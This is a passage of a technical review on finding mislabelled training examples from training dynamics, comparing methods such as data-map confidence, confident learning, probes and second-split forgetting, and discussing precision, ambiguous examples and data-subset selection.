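The rule flags wrong labels when errors are spread evenly, because they score below the threshold samples, but if every mislabelled bird is labelled "dog", those labels score far above the threshold samples and the rule misses them. The cut-off is the 99th percentile of the threshold samples' scores, so the rule can still catch wrong labels that score somewhat above a typical threshold sample. Pleiss and colleagues found high precision and recall with 20% systematic errors, but recall fell at 30% and 40%. With 40% systematic errors on CIFAR-10, removing the flagged images only reduced the test error from 43.7% to 41.3%, while training on the correct labels alone gave 10.8%.

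Pleiss and colleagues suspect that such extreme cases are uncommon. But people confuse certain pairs of classes, such as trucks and automobiles, more often than others, so examples just above the cut-off are worth checking if their highest-scoring alternative label is known to be confused with the assigned one.

*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* keeps the fake class but replaces the score and the percentile. The new score uses the entropy of each prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes. The entropy is given a positive sign if the model's top prediction matches the label and a negative sign otherwise, then summed over all epochs. The cut-off is the mean score of the fake class. If real errors scored like the fake class, this cut-off would miss about half of them. On the crowd labels of CIFAR-100, however, the method reached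 an F1 of 81%, which requires a recall of at least 69%, so most real errors in that dataset must score lower than the average fake-class image. AUM reached an F1 of 75%, but because the two methods differ in both score and cut-off, the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

### Comparing examples with probes

Threshold samples can only show whether an example behaves like an error. *Metadata Archaeology* (Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2022) uses several types of reference example, called probes, with 250 of each type. They include typical images, atypical images, images with random labels and images blurred by added noise. The probes are part of the training set because the loss trajectories of examples outside it can diverge from those of examples inside it.

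The method classifies an unknown example by finding the 20 probes with the most similar loss trajectories. If 14 of them have random labels, three are atypical and three are typical, the example counts as 70% mislabelled, 15% atypical and 15% typical. Because the method compares whole trajectories, it can in principle distinguish an unusual image that the model learns late from a mislabelled one that takes even longer to fit.

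Siddiqui and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using held-out probes. The method assigned 82% of them to the right type when choosing among the four most distinct types (chance is 25%), and 78% after they added two types with overlapping trajectories (chance is 17%). Real examples are less clear-cut. The ImageNet images that the method matched with random-label probes included mislabelled digital watches, but also images in which the object was barely visible and images that showed several objects.

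Random-label probes are easy to make for any dataset, but they share the weakness of threshold samples when label errors are systematic. Typical and atypical probes are harder to obtain. Siddiqui and colleagues selected them using published scores that measure how well models predict an image after training on subsets of the data that exclude it. A new dataset has no such scores, and computing them takes many training runs.

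Equal numbers of probes also distort the percentages. Suppose there are only two types, correct and mislabelled, and 14 of the 20 nearest probes are mislabelled. If both types were equally common in the dataset, the odds of an error would be 14 to 6. If only 1% of labels are wrong, the odds are

(14/6) × (1/99) ≈ 0.024,

which is a probability of about 2%. With 40% wrong labels, the same 14 neighbours imply 61%. The linear classifier of Swayamdipta and colleagues needs the same correction, because they also fitted it on equal numbers of both types.

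### Estimating how many labels are wrong

The correction requires an estimate of the overall error rate. The estimate would also give a simple cut-off, so if about 10% of labels are wrong, one could flag the lowest-scoring 10% of examples. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, compared several estimates, including the share of training examples on which the model's prediction disagrees with the given label. They fine-tuned a pretrained image model and checked it early and late in training.

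| Labels | Actually wrong | Disagreement after 2 epochs | Disagreement after 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 0% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, crowd majority vote | 8.3% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, single crowd worker | 16.5% | 17.7% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-100, original | 0% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, crowd | 41.3% | 42.0% | 0.0% |

(Li and colleagues treat the original CIFAR labels as correct.)

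The estimates are surprisingly good after two epochs but worthless after 40, because by then the model has memorised the errors. Even when the estimated total is accurate, the rule can misjudge individual examples. The share it flags equals *ρ* × recall / precision, where *ρ* is the true error rate, so missed errors and false alarms can cancel out. This probably happened with the CIFAR-100 crowd labels, since the same model disagreed with 8.8% of the original labels.

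The early estimate also requires the model to have already learned the task. On Food-101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes, Li and colleagues replaced 40% of the labels with random ones. After two epochs the model predicted fewer than half of the given labels, which would suggest an error rate above 50%.

### Scoring data the model never trained on

In all these methods, the model trains on the labels it is supposed to check, so it can memorise them. Alwis, Chandra and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Loss Knows Best*, their work on video annotations. They train a model on one set of videos, save a checkpoint after each of 200 epochs, and compute the mean loss over all checkpoints for every frame of other videos. This is the Cumulative Sample Loss described earlier, except that the model cannot memorise the labels under review because it never trains on them.

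One test used Cholec80, a set of 80 recordings of gallbladder operations in which every frame is labelled with one of seven phases. Alwis and colleagues gave stretches of ten test videos the wrong phase label. In ten others they swapped two neighbouring phases, so each frame still matched its label but the order was wrong. They measured the results with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct frame, which is 50% for guessing.

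| Score and model | Wrong phase | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the last checkpoint, sequence model | 81.8% | 44.6% |
| Mean loss over checkpoints, sequence model | 92.0% | 78.5% |
| Mean loss over checkpoints, single-frame model | 98.4% | 48.1% |

Averaging over checkpoints helped with both kinds of error, even though the model had not memorised anything about these frames. The choice of model mattered just as much. A network that processes one frame at a time cannot detect that two phases are in the wrong order, but it was better than the sequence model at finding wrong phase labels. On EgoPER, a set of first-person cooking videos, the AUC was only 57% to 70%, depending on the task.

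Alwis and colleagues set the cut-off using either a threshold from a validation set or a fixed percentage of the highest-scoring frames. A fixed percentage suits a team that can review only a limited number of frames, but it flags the same number however many are mislabelled. They stress that a high score does not prove an error, since rare phases and unclear images also raise the loss. Checking a whole dataset this way requires cross-validation, in which each part of the data is scored by a model trained on the other parts. Splitting the data into five parts therefore requires five training runs.

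### What to do with a flagged example

Inspecting the flagged examples by hand is the safest choice, because a person can tell a labelling mistake from an unusual or ambiguous case, but whether it is practical depends on the length of the list. At a minute each, the 31 flagged WinoGrande examples would take half an hour and the 15,000 from SNLI would take 250 hours. Reviewers should not see the given labels, and the list should include some unflagged examples, so that they don't just assume every label is wrong. Inspection can also reveal recurring mistakes, which Pleiss and colleagues suggest companies use to correct their annotation process.

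Relabelling is most valuable when data are scarce, because it repairs an example instead of discarding it. In a medical imaging example, *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reduced test errors by 33.8% by fine-tuning a network on corrected data, although it found the label errors from the network's internal features instead of its training dynamics. Automatic relabelling is riskier because it would often replace one wrong label with another. Li and colleagues developed a detector for people who have only the final model. It compares the pattern of weights that an example's gradient would change with the average pattern for each class, and proposes the class that fits best. For wrongly labelled images, the proposed class was correct in 39% to 93% of cases, depending on the dataset and model, with a median of 73%.

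Siddiqui and colleagues mix an example's original label with the model's predicted label. If an example counts as 70% mislabelled, its new label gives a weight of 0.3 to the original class and 0.7 to the predicted class. With extreme noise on CIFAR-10, this gave an accuracy of about 59%, compared with 47% for an earlier method designed for label noise.

Dropping flagged examples takes no human time, and in a large dataset the false alarms may do little harm. If 24% of the flagged SNLI examples are good, dropping every flagged example would lose 3,600 good ones, less than 1% of the dataset. When Li and colleagues dropped the examples their detector flagged and retrained, accuracy rose in all 22 noisy image settings, by 11.6 points on average. Dropping the same number of random examples changed accuracy by less than two points.

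However, the good examples lost in this way tend to come disproportionately from small classes. George and colleagues found that detectors were more likely to flag examples from these classes, so filtering usually made the classes more unequal in size. Filtering each class separately made no consistent difference to the final model's performance. It is therefore sensible to compare class counts before and after filtering, and to inspect flagged examples from small classes by hand.

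Down-weighting multiplies an example's loss by the estimated probability that its label is right. It avoids a hard cut-off between examples with nearly equal scores, but it needs realistic probabilities, which a ranking does not supply. It may also only delay memorisation. In the earlier worked case, the mislabelled image contributed a gradient of size 0.95 on its own speck of dust. A weight of 0.2 reduces this to 0.19, but no other example contributes an opposing gradient, so down-weighting probably works best with short training.

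The remaining option is to keep the input and discard its label. Semi-supervised methods can learn from unlabelled inputs, for instance by training the model on its own confident predictions. George and colleagues note that this preserves the original distribution of inputs, including unusual ones that filtering would remove. It doesn't help if the input is the problem, such as an image too blurred to recognise. It also discards any partial information in the label. For example, someone who labels a truck as an automobile has still correctly ruled out the animal classes.

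## How often the flagged examples are really wrong

Whether to inspect, relabel or drop flagged examples depends on the share that are wrong, called the precision. Dropping them all does little harm if 90% are wrong, but someone has to read through them if only 10% are. Precision depends on the dataset as well as the detector, so a figure from one dataset may not hold on another.

### The same detector on cleaner data

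Suppose a detector flags 80% of the mislabeled examples in a dataset and 5% of the correctly labeled ones. In 10,000 examples with 5% wrong labels, it flags 400 of the 500 mislabeled examples and 475 of the 9,500 correct ones. Its precision is 400/875, or 46%. If only 1% of the labels are wrong, its precision falls to 14%.

| Wrong labels | Errors flagged | Errors missed | Correct examples flagged | Precision |
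|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 400 | 80% |
| 5% | 400 | 100 | 475 | 46% |
| 1% | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |

If *ρ* is the share of wrong labels, *r* the recall and *f* the share of correct examples that the detector flags, then

precision = *rρ* / (*rρ* + *f*(1 − *ρ*)).

With 1% wrong labels and the same recall, a precision of 80% would require *f* to fall from 5% to 0.2%.

A list of flagged examples can be useful even if only 14% of them are wrong. A reviewer would find 80 errors by reading 575 flagged examples, but would have to read about 8,000 randomly chosen examples to find as many. Removing all the flagged examples without reviewing them, however, would discard about six correct examples for every error.

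The AUC, which Alwis and colleagues used for their surgical videos, doesn't reflect this problem. It is 87.5% in every row of the table if ties count as half. Their AUCs of 92% and 98% therefore don't show what share of the flagged frames would be wrong.

Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Error Detection*, advise against the AUC for this reason and use average precision instead. This is the mean of the precisions measured at each actual error, going down the ranking from the most suspicious example. If a dataset has three errors and they rank first, third and sixth, the precisions are 1, 2/3 and 1/2, and the average is 0.72. A random ranking has an average precision of about *ρ*, so the score can only be interpreted alongside the share of wrong labels.

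### Injected errors and real ones

Klie and colleagues reimplemented 18 detection methods and ran them on nine English datasets. Some tasks assign one label to a whole text, and others label single words or phrases. One of the methods is confidence from data maps. Another, classification uncertainty, uses only the given label's probability at the end of training. That probability comes from ten-fold cross-validation, so no model scores an example it trained on.

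| Dataset | Where the errors come from | Share wrong | Average precision, data-map confidence | Average precision, cross-validated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS (travel requests) | injected at random | 4.8% | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| GUM (parts of speech) | injected at random | 5.0% | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| SST (film review sentences) | injected at random | 4.9% | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Companies (phrases in requests) | crowd labels, corrected by experts | 23.8% | 0.66 | 0.70 |
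| Forex (phrases in requests) | crowd labels, corrected by experts | 7.8% | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Flights (phrases in requests) | crowd labels, corrected by experts | 4.1% | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Plank (parts of speech in tweets) | two annotations disagree | 11.8% | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | a detector's flags, checked by crowd workers | 2.0% | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| CoNLL-2003 (names in news) | a detector's flags, corrected by hand | 4.8% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

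Confidence found the injected errors in ATIS and GUM almost perfectly, but its results on IMDb and CoNLL-2003 were far worse. Injected errors in WinoGrande were also much easier to find than real ones. Those in SST were not easy to find, though. A mildly worded review sentence may not clearly contradict either label, so flipping its label may not make it stand out.

The raw scores can mislead when the error rates differ. Confidence scored 0.66 on Companies and 0.14 on CoNLL-2003, but both are a little less than three times what a random ranking would score. On IMDb, 0.25 is about twelve times the random level. (The ratio has its own limits, since no ranking of Companies can exceed 4.2 times the random level.)

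The low scores on IMDb and CoNLL-2003 may also understate how well data-map confidence finds errors. Researchers found the known errors in both datasets by running another detector and having people check what it flagged. Any error that detector missed still counts as a correct label, so data-map confidence scores lower when it ranks such an error near the top. The size of this effect is hard to estimate without relabelling a random sample of each dataset.

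Klie and colleagues write that data-map confidence matches classification uncertainty and sometimes outperforms it. In their table, it is better on only two datasets, both with injected errors. Classification uncertainty, computed from cross-validated probabilities, scored higher on all six datasets whose errors came from human annotators, although on Plank the two methods also used different models. Cross-validation takes ten training runs instead of one. Without it, classification uncertainty detects errors poorly because the final model has memorised many of them. On IMDb, the share of errors in the top 10% of its ranking fell by 62 percentage points. Data-map confidence, which averages over epochs, is therefore probably the better choice if only one training run is feasible, but cross-validation is at least worth trying if ten are.

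Errors in CoNLL-2003 were so hard to find partly because many of them are inconsistencies. For example, when a country's name stands for its sports team, annotators sometimes labelled it a location and sometimes an organisation. Klie and colleagues sorted the 293 known errors by how many of 16 methods found them, counting the top 10% of each ranking as flagged. At least half of the methods found 50 of the errors, which were classed as easy, and fewer than a quarter found 165 others, which were classed as hard. About half of the easy errors were inconsistencies, compared with about three quarters of the hard ones. In the hard group, data-map confidence found 17% of the outright errors and 5% of the inconsistencies.

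The model learns inconsistencies that occur often because they are a pattern in the data. A much simpler method, which counts how often the same words have different labels, found 63% of the medium-difficulty inconsistencies, while data-map confidence found 23%. Listing near-identical inputs with different labels takes little effort and could catch errors that training dynamics miss.

### Confident learning, the main rival

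Confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues released as the software Cleanlab, also relies on cross-validation. For each class, it averages the probability that the model gives that class across the examples labelled with it. If this average is 0.85 for "contradiction" in a dataset of sentence pairs, a pair labelled "entailment" counts as a probable error when the model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.90. Counting these cases for every pair of classes gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong and which classes annotators confuse, so the method needs no separate cut-off.

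The method's precision varies widely. *Comparing Methods for Automatic Identification of Mislabeled Data* (Sweeney, 2021) reports that human checks of ten datasets confirmed between 15% and 89% of its flags. On IMDb, crowd workers confirmed 725 of 1,310. In the comparison by Klie and colleagues, a simpler method that flags every example whose label differs from the cross-validated prediction had an equal or higher F1 on eight of the nine datasets.

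Sweeney compared three methods on MNLI, a dataset of about 400,000 sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral to the other. All three used RoBERTa-large. Cartography flagged every pair whose mean confidence over 12 epochs was below 0.05. The third method, ensembling, trained ten linear classifiers on the fine-tuned model's representations and flagged pairs for which most of the classifiers predicted a different label from the one given. Sweeney then relabelled 102 flagged pairs per method without seeing the original labels.

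| Method | Pairs flagged | Where the sample came from | Share wrong in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-map confidence | 19,636 | top 500 | 88% |
| Confident learning | 24,687 | top 500 | 55% |
| Ensembling | 20,684 | about 14,000 unanimous votes | 9.8% |

The gap between 88% and 55% is too large to be sampling error, and it is the best direct evidence that data-map confidence can beat confident learning on real errors. But there was only one annotator, and the cartography method's author sat on the thesis committee. Neither figure can be fairly compared with the 9.8% for ensembling, because that sample came from a much longer list.

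The 88% applies only to the top 500, and Sweeney's other counts suggest that precision is lower in the rest of the list. The cartography and ensembling lists share 12,086 pairs. Only about 6,700 of the ensembling flags were not unanimous, so at least 5,400 of the shared pairs come from the unanimous group. If about 10% of that group is wrong, it contains only 1,400 errors, so at least 4,000 of the shared pairs have correct labels. These are false alarms on the cartography list too, so its overall precision is at most about 80%. Anyone deciding whether to drop a whole list should therefore check a random sample from all of it. If 60 of 100 sampled examples turn out to be wrong, the list's precision is probably between 50% and 70%.

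The cartography and confident learning lists share more than 11,000 pairs but rank them very differently. Fewer than a fifth of the top 500 pairs on one list are also in the top 500 on the other, and the rank correlation over the shared pairs is close to zero. Running both methods may therefore find more errors than running either alone, at least for a team that can only review the top of each list.

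#### Results on images

Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets*, compared confident learning with several other methods, but did not include data-map confidence. The most similar method they tested is TracIn, which adds up the size of an example's gradients over several checkpoints. An example has large gradients for as long as the model fails to fit its label, so TracIn ranks examples in roughly the same way as the mean loss. The table shows F1 scores, with the F1 from flagging every image, 2*ρ*/(1 + *ρ*), in the third column.

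| Labels | Share wrong | Flagging everything | Confident learning | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 60% | 75% | 77% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, each class confused with one other | 30% | 46% | 96% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, errors on confusable images | 10% | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, one crowd worker | 17% | 29% | 88% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100, random errors | 60% | 75% | 73% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100, each class confused with one other | 30% | 46% | 75% | 72% |
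| CIFAR-100, errors on confusable images | 10% | 18% | 58% | 62% |
| CIFAR-100, one crowd worker | 40% | 57% | 74% | 77% |

With 60% random errors, confident learning was no better than flagging everything. Srikanth and colleagues suspect that their fully fine-tuned models had overfitted the wrong labels. On the crowd labels, TracIn led by about three points, but this depended partly on confident learning, which supplied its cut-off. TracIn's F1 is very sensitive to the cut-off. Srikanth and colleagues also used correct validation labels to decide when to stop training, which someone cleaning a real dataset may not have.

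They also tried a detector that never trains on the labels, so it cannot memorise them. It uses CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, to choose the class name that best fits each image, and flags the image if that name differs from the label. On the CIFAR-100 crowd labels it reached 78%, the best result of all the methods. But CLIP still confuses similar classes, and the detector was much weaker when errors fell on confusable images, with an F1 of only 33% on CIFAR-100.

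Two further datasets, CheXpert and METER-ML, contain an unknown number of real label errors. CheXpert has 224,316 chest X-rays, with labels that a program extracted from radiology reports. METER-ML has 86,599 aerial and satellite images of sites that emit methane. Srikanth and colleagues removed suspicious labels using confident learning on top of a pretrained image model, then retrained, and tested the result on labels that experts had agreed on. Removal helped most with roughly 4,000 to 20,000 training images. When they trained on 5% of METER-ML, the AUC for recognising landfills rose by six points. With larger training sets, results changed little, sometimes improving and sometimes getting worse. Discarding a whole image because of one suspicious label generally worked badly, since the image's other labels could be right.

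#### No winner on text and tables

George and colleagues benchmarked ten detectors on 19 text and tabular datasets labelled by imperfect rules, with between 3% and 50% of the labels wrong. The detectors included confident learning, forgetting events and the area under the margin, but again not data-map confidence. The classifiers were linear models and boosted trees, so the results may not carry over to neural networks.

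No detector was clearly the best. AGRA, which flags an example when its gradient points away from the average gradient of other examples, did consistently well, but its results overlapped with those of most other detectors. George and colleagues then replaced the rule-based labels with labels that were random for 30% of the examples. Filtering usually worked better on these random errors, but how well a detector did on them did not predict how well it did on the rule-based errors. A published ranking based on random errors is therefore a weak reason to prefer one method for a real dataset.

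George and colleagues found that detectors worked better on datasets where the underlying classifier performed well. Klie and colleagues found much the same across classifiers that label whole texts or single words, but not across those that label phrases. It may be more useful to start with a good classifier than to compare many scores computed from a poor one.

### Different kinds of hard example

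Most of these tests involve only wrong labels. In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) built H-CAT, a benchmark that also includes other reasons an example may be hard to learn. They started from MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have very few label errors, and altered a known share of the images or labels. They gave some images wrong labels, either at random or according to which classes people are likely to confuse. For others, they kept the label but added noise to the image or replaced it with an unrelated one, such as a CIFAR photograph among the MNIST digits. They made a third group atypical by zooming in or shifting the image partly out of the frame.

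Seedat and colleagues ran 13 methods on eight kinds of hardness, in more than 14,000 combinations of method, dataset, network, share of altered examples and random seed. Methods that follow the model's probabilities or logits during training, including data maps, Data-IQ and the area under the margin, gave the best rankings overall and were among the most stable between runs. Seedat also led the work on Data-IQ, but closely related methods did not differ significantly from one another in the benchmark.

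Label errors that depended on the image were harder to find than random ones. For image-dependent errors, H-CAT favours a method that measures how far an example lies from typical members of its class in the model's internal representation. This fits the earlier argument about systematic errors, because a model can learn to reproduce a common labelling mistake while still placing the image near others of its true class.

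H-CAT is of limited use to anyone cleaning labels because it measures only whether a method ranks the altered examples as hard. A method scores well if it gives a high rank to a correctly labelled image that is merely zoomed in, but someone looking for wrong labels would count that as a false alarm. Seedat and colleagues state that one cannot tell from the scores which kind of hardness a dataset contains.

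They advise using these methods only when hard examples are a small share of the data, because the rankings got worse as the share rose towards one half. Many errors corrupt the model that produces the ranking, which lowers recall and raises the number of false alarms. Very few errors leave the model intact, but precision is then at its lowest, because even a small false-alarm rate fills the list with correct examples. Lists are probably most useful when errors are neither very rare nor very common, and a list from a very clean dataset needs human review even if the detector is good.

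### Rare examples and second-split forgetting

A correct example with no similar examples in the dataset has low confidence early in training, just like an error. Second-split forgetting is one proposal for separating the two. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, use what happens when the model stops seeing an example:

1. Split the training data into two parts, A and B.
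2. Train the model on A until it has fitted the labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Continue training on B alone, and check the predictions for A after every epoch.
4. For each example in A, record the epoch after which the model never again predicts the given label.

Examples that the model forgets quickly are probably mislabelled. Swapping the two parts and repeating the procedure scores the examples in B.

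An invented example shows why this could work. Suppose a photograph of an ordinary cat is labelled "dog". The features it shares with other cats contribute −3 to the model's score for "dog", and memorised details of the photograph contribute +5, so the total is +2 and the model predicts "dog". Part B contains many correctly labelled cats, and training on them changes the shared features' contribution from −3 to −6. The total becomes −1, and the model forgets the wrong label. A correctly labelled dog of a rare breed shares almost nothing with the examples in B, so its memorised score of +2 barely changes and the model still predicts "dog".

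The paper's proof uses a linear classifier whose inputs are each the sum of a group average and their own random noise. One step requires the number of dimensions to be at least a constant times *n*² log(*n*/*δ*), where *n* is the number of examples and *δ* is the permitted probability of failure. For 1,000 examples, this is in the millions. With so many dimensions, the noise in one example hardly overlaps with the noise in another, so memorised details survive the second round of training. The proof also assumes that part B contains no mislabelled or rare examples.

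A random split of a real dataset would not meet the second assumption. Scattered random errors in B should do little harm, because they do not consistently teach the model the same wrong label for any group of images. Systematic errors are a bigger problem. If annotators labelled every aeroplane over water a ship, B would contain the same mistake, and further training would reinforce it instead of erasing it.

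The method has had few independent tests. H-CAT excludes it because the method needs a second dataset for fine-tuning, and Srikanth and colleagues describe it but leave it out of their comparison.

George and colleagues' survey describes another remedy: using data augmentation to create altered copies of the training examples. The copies should help the model learn a rare but clear example and so improve its score. An example whose input does not determine the label should stay uncertain however many copies there are. Augmentation could therefore help separate rare examples from disputed ones. It seems less suited to telling rare examples from errors, because copies of a mislabelled image carry the same wrong label and make that label easier to memorise.

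### Disputed examples

In the sentence "They were visiting relatives", "visiting" can be a verb or an adjective. Klie and colleagues use this example to distinguish ambiguity from error, since neither label is wrong. A detector may not be able to distinguish the two. If competent annotators would split 60 to 40 over an example and the dataset records only one annotator's answer, there is a 40% chance that the given label is the less common one. The model's confidence in that label is then low even though the annotator made no mistake.

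Swayamdipta and colleagues compared positions on the data map with annotator agreement for SNLI sentence pairs that had labels from five annotators. Annotators tended to agree on pairs with high confidence and disagreed more often on pairs with low confidence. The comparison probably understates the disagreement, because a pair needs a majority label to enter the training set, which excludes the pairs that divided annotators most. It is unclear whether confidence has the same relation to annotator agreement in models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only small additions to the weights.

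The precision figures can therefore include ambiguous examples as well as wrong ones. Swayamdipta and colleagues counted the two together when they re-annotated flagged examples, and Sweeney's 88% includes every pair for which one person chose a different label. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, whom Sweeney cites, let annotators rate such sentence pairs on a sliding scale and found that the judgements sometimes formed separate clusters. More than half of the pairs on Sweeney's cartography list were labelled "neutral", although the three labels are about equally common in MNLI, perhaps because the border between "neutral" and the other two labels depends on how much a reader is willing to assume.

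More annotators can help separate wrong labels from ambiguous examples. If five new annotators all reject the given label, it is almost certainly wrong. If they split three to two, a correction would only replace one defensible answer with another. Klie and colleagues list several options for disputed examples: removing them, making the annotation guidelines more precise, or training on soft labels, which give each answer a share of the weight. Removing disputed examples makes the dataset look more clear-cut than the task is, so a model trained on the rest may be too confident about similar inputs.

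H-CAT has no category for disputed examples, so its good results for confidence-based methods do not show how often these methods flag disputed examples as errors.

### Easy examples that are wrong

A model can also be highly confident in a wrong label. Datasets often contain annotation artefacts, which are accidental clues that let a model guess the label without doing the task. In MNLI, sentence pairs that share many words are often labelled "entailment". The premise "The lawyer beside the judge smiled" does not entail the hypothesis "The judge smiled", but a model that relies on shared words would predict that it does. If an annotator wrongly labels this pair "entailment", the label matches the clue, so the model learns the error early and with high confidence. If the annotator labels the pair correctly, a detector may flag the correct label because it conflicts with the clue.

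Sweeney's results suggest that such a clue influences RoBERTa-large. HANS is a test set of sentence pairs like this one, in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. After training on all of MNLI, the model was right on 99% of the HANS pairs with entailment and 61% of those without. Sweeney also retrained without the flagged examples, to see whether the detectors had removed pairs that contradict the clue. Accuracy on the pairs without entailment fell to 11% after removing the cartography list, but also after removing the same number of random examples, only about 5% of the data. Such a large drop from removing so few random examples suggests that HANS accuracy varies a lot between training runs, so the experiment is inconclusive.

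Some researchers distrust easy examples for this reason. Swayamdipta and colleagues mention AFLite, an algorithm that removes examples whose labels simple classifiers predict too reliably. Removing low-confidence examples as probable errors and keeping the easiest ones does roughly the opposite, and may increase the share of examples that a model can solve using artefacts.

Mandal (2025), in *When is dataset cartography ineffective?*, reports that using the regions of a data map to choose training data did not make models more robust to misleading clues. The task was SQuAD, in which a model answers a question by marking a stretch of text in a passage. The misleading clues came from Adversarial SQuAD, which adds sentences to the passages that resemble an answer but do not contain it. The experiment did not test whether training dynamics can find errors, so it does not show that low confidence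 is a poor sign of a wrong answer in SQuAD.

When answers are spans of text, a correct label may also get low confidence just because of where annotators chose to begin and end it. For example, "1876" and "in 1876" may both be acceptable, but the dataset may record only one. If the model divides its probability evenly between them, its confidence in the recorded answer can't exceed 0.5. Before using these scores on text spans, it helps to check how often the model's preferred answer differs from the recorded one by only a word or two.

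Planted data could be harder to notice than artefacts. Suppose someone adds 50 photographs of stop signs with a yellow sticker, all labelled "speed limit", so that the trained model will misread any stop sign with that sticker. Because all 50 images share the sticker, their combined gradient on it is 50 times that of one image. The model could learn the false rule early and give these labels high confidence and low variability. George and colleagues exclude deliberate poisoning from their benchmark, and none of the other comparisons include it. A low-confidence list is not designed to find planted examples, so a clean-looking data map is not evidence that they are absent.

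Auditing the unflagged examples is the only way to learn what a detector has missed. If a reviewer checks 300 random examples from the easy region and finds no errors, the error rate there is probably below 1%, since the 95% upper limit is about 3 divided by the number checked. In a region of 100,000 examples, there could still be up to 1,000 errors. An audit of this size would almost certainly miss the 50 stop signs, so data from an untrusted source also needs to be searched for repeated features that always occur with the same label.

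## Choosing which examples to train on

A cleaned dataset may still be larger than necessary because many of its examples are redundant. Training on a well-chosen subset takes less time and sometimes produces a model that performs better on unfamiliar data. The scores from the data map can also guide this choice, but the most instructive examples can look much like errors.

### Training on one region of the data map

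Swayamdipta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on all of WinoGrande, scored every example, and then fine-tuned the pretrained model again on only a third of the data. They chose that third in several ways, tuned the training settings for each choice, and averaged the results over three random seeds. They tested the models on WinoGrande's validation questions and on the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older set of similar puzzles. The older set serves as an out-of-distribution test, meaning one collected independently of the training data.

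| Training data | Accuracy on WinoGrande | Accuracy on the Winograd Schema Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Third with the most forgetting | 75.5% | 84.8% |
| Third chosen by AFLite | 76.8% | 86.6% |
| Third with the lowest confidence (hard-to-learn) | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Third with the highest variability (ambiguous) | 78.7% | 87.6% |

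On WinoGrande, a model trained on the ambiguous third of the data scored 5.4 points higher than one trained on a random third, and only one point lower than one trained on the full dataset. The 5.4-point gap is about 68 of the 1,268 validation questions, too many to attribute to chance. Training on the high-confidence third gave worse results than training on random examples on both tests.

The out-of-distribution gain is less certain. The Winograd test has 424 questions, so the ambiguous third's lead of 1.6 points over the full dataset comes to about seven questions. Accuracy measured on so few questions has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, and extra seeds don't reduce it because every run uses the same questions. The WinoGrande comparison probably favours models trained on hard examples, because AFLite removed predictable questions from the official evaluation data.

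Swayamdipta and colleagues repeated the experiment on SNLI, MNLI and QNLI. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence from a passage contains the answer to a question.

| Training set and test | All | Random third | Hard-to-learn third | Ambiguous third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, own test set | 92.0% | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| SNLI, NLI Diagnostics | 61.8% | 60.4% | 62.0% | 63.5% |
| MNLI, own validation set | 90.2% | 89.8% | 89.5% | 90.1% |
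| MNLI, NLI Diagnostics | 65.0% | 64.6% | 65.3% | 66.9% |
| QNLI, own validation set | 93.7% | 92.7% | 93.3% | 93.8% |
| QNLI, Adversarial SQuAD | 81.7% | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.9% |

Training on the ambiguous third gave the best out-of-distribution result every time, and its in-distribution result was within 0.1 points of the full dataset's or slightly better. But NLI Diagnostics has only 1,105 hand-written sentence pairs, and the SNLI and MNLI results are from the best of three seeds instead of the average. The QNLI result is the strongest, because its adversarial test has 5,324 questions and the gain over the full dataset was 2.2 points. It may not carry over to other versions of the task, because Mandal found no such gain on Adversarial SQuAD when the model had to mark the answer in the passage.

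When data has few errors, the hardest examples may be even more useful for training than the ambiguous ones. *Harnessing Dataset Cartography for Improved Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2023) reports this for tasks that test whether a model can understand new combinations of familiar words. The sentences in one of its datasets, COGS, are generated from a grammar, so the answers are correct by construction. Its subsets were also larger, at half of the data, and the selection method added examples from the rest of the dataset if they contained words missing from the subset.

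Selecting data this way doesn't save computation the first time, because it requires training on the full dataset to get the scores and then training again on the subset. It is useful if several models will train on the same subset, if a model that takes less computation to train can supply the scores, or if the aim is a more robust model.

### Why easy examples are still needed

Swayamdipta and colleagues also varied the size of the ambiguous subset. The model did well on both tests when trained on the most ambiguous 25% or more of WinoGrande, but it performed at chance with 17% or less, even after several restarts. Size can't fully explain this failure. Although large pretrained models sometimes fail to train on small datasets, 17% of WinoGrande is still about 6,900 examples, and random subsets worked until they shrank to 1% of the data.

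Swayamdipta and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the 17% subset with easy-to-learn examples. The model learned again, and was more accurate on WinoGrande's own questions than a model trained on a random subset of the same size. On the Winograd Schema Challenge it was no more accurate, and sometimes less. Replacing many more examples lowered accuracy. The researchers leave the best mixture as an open problem.

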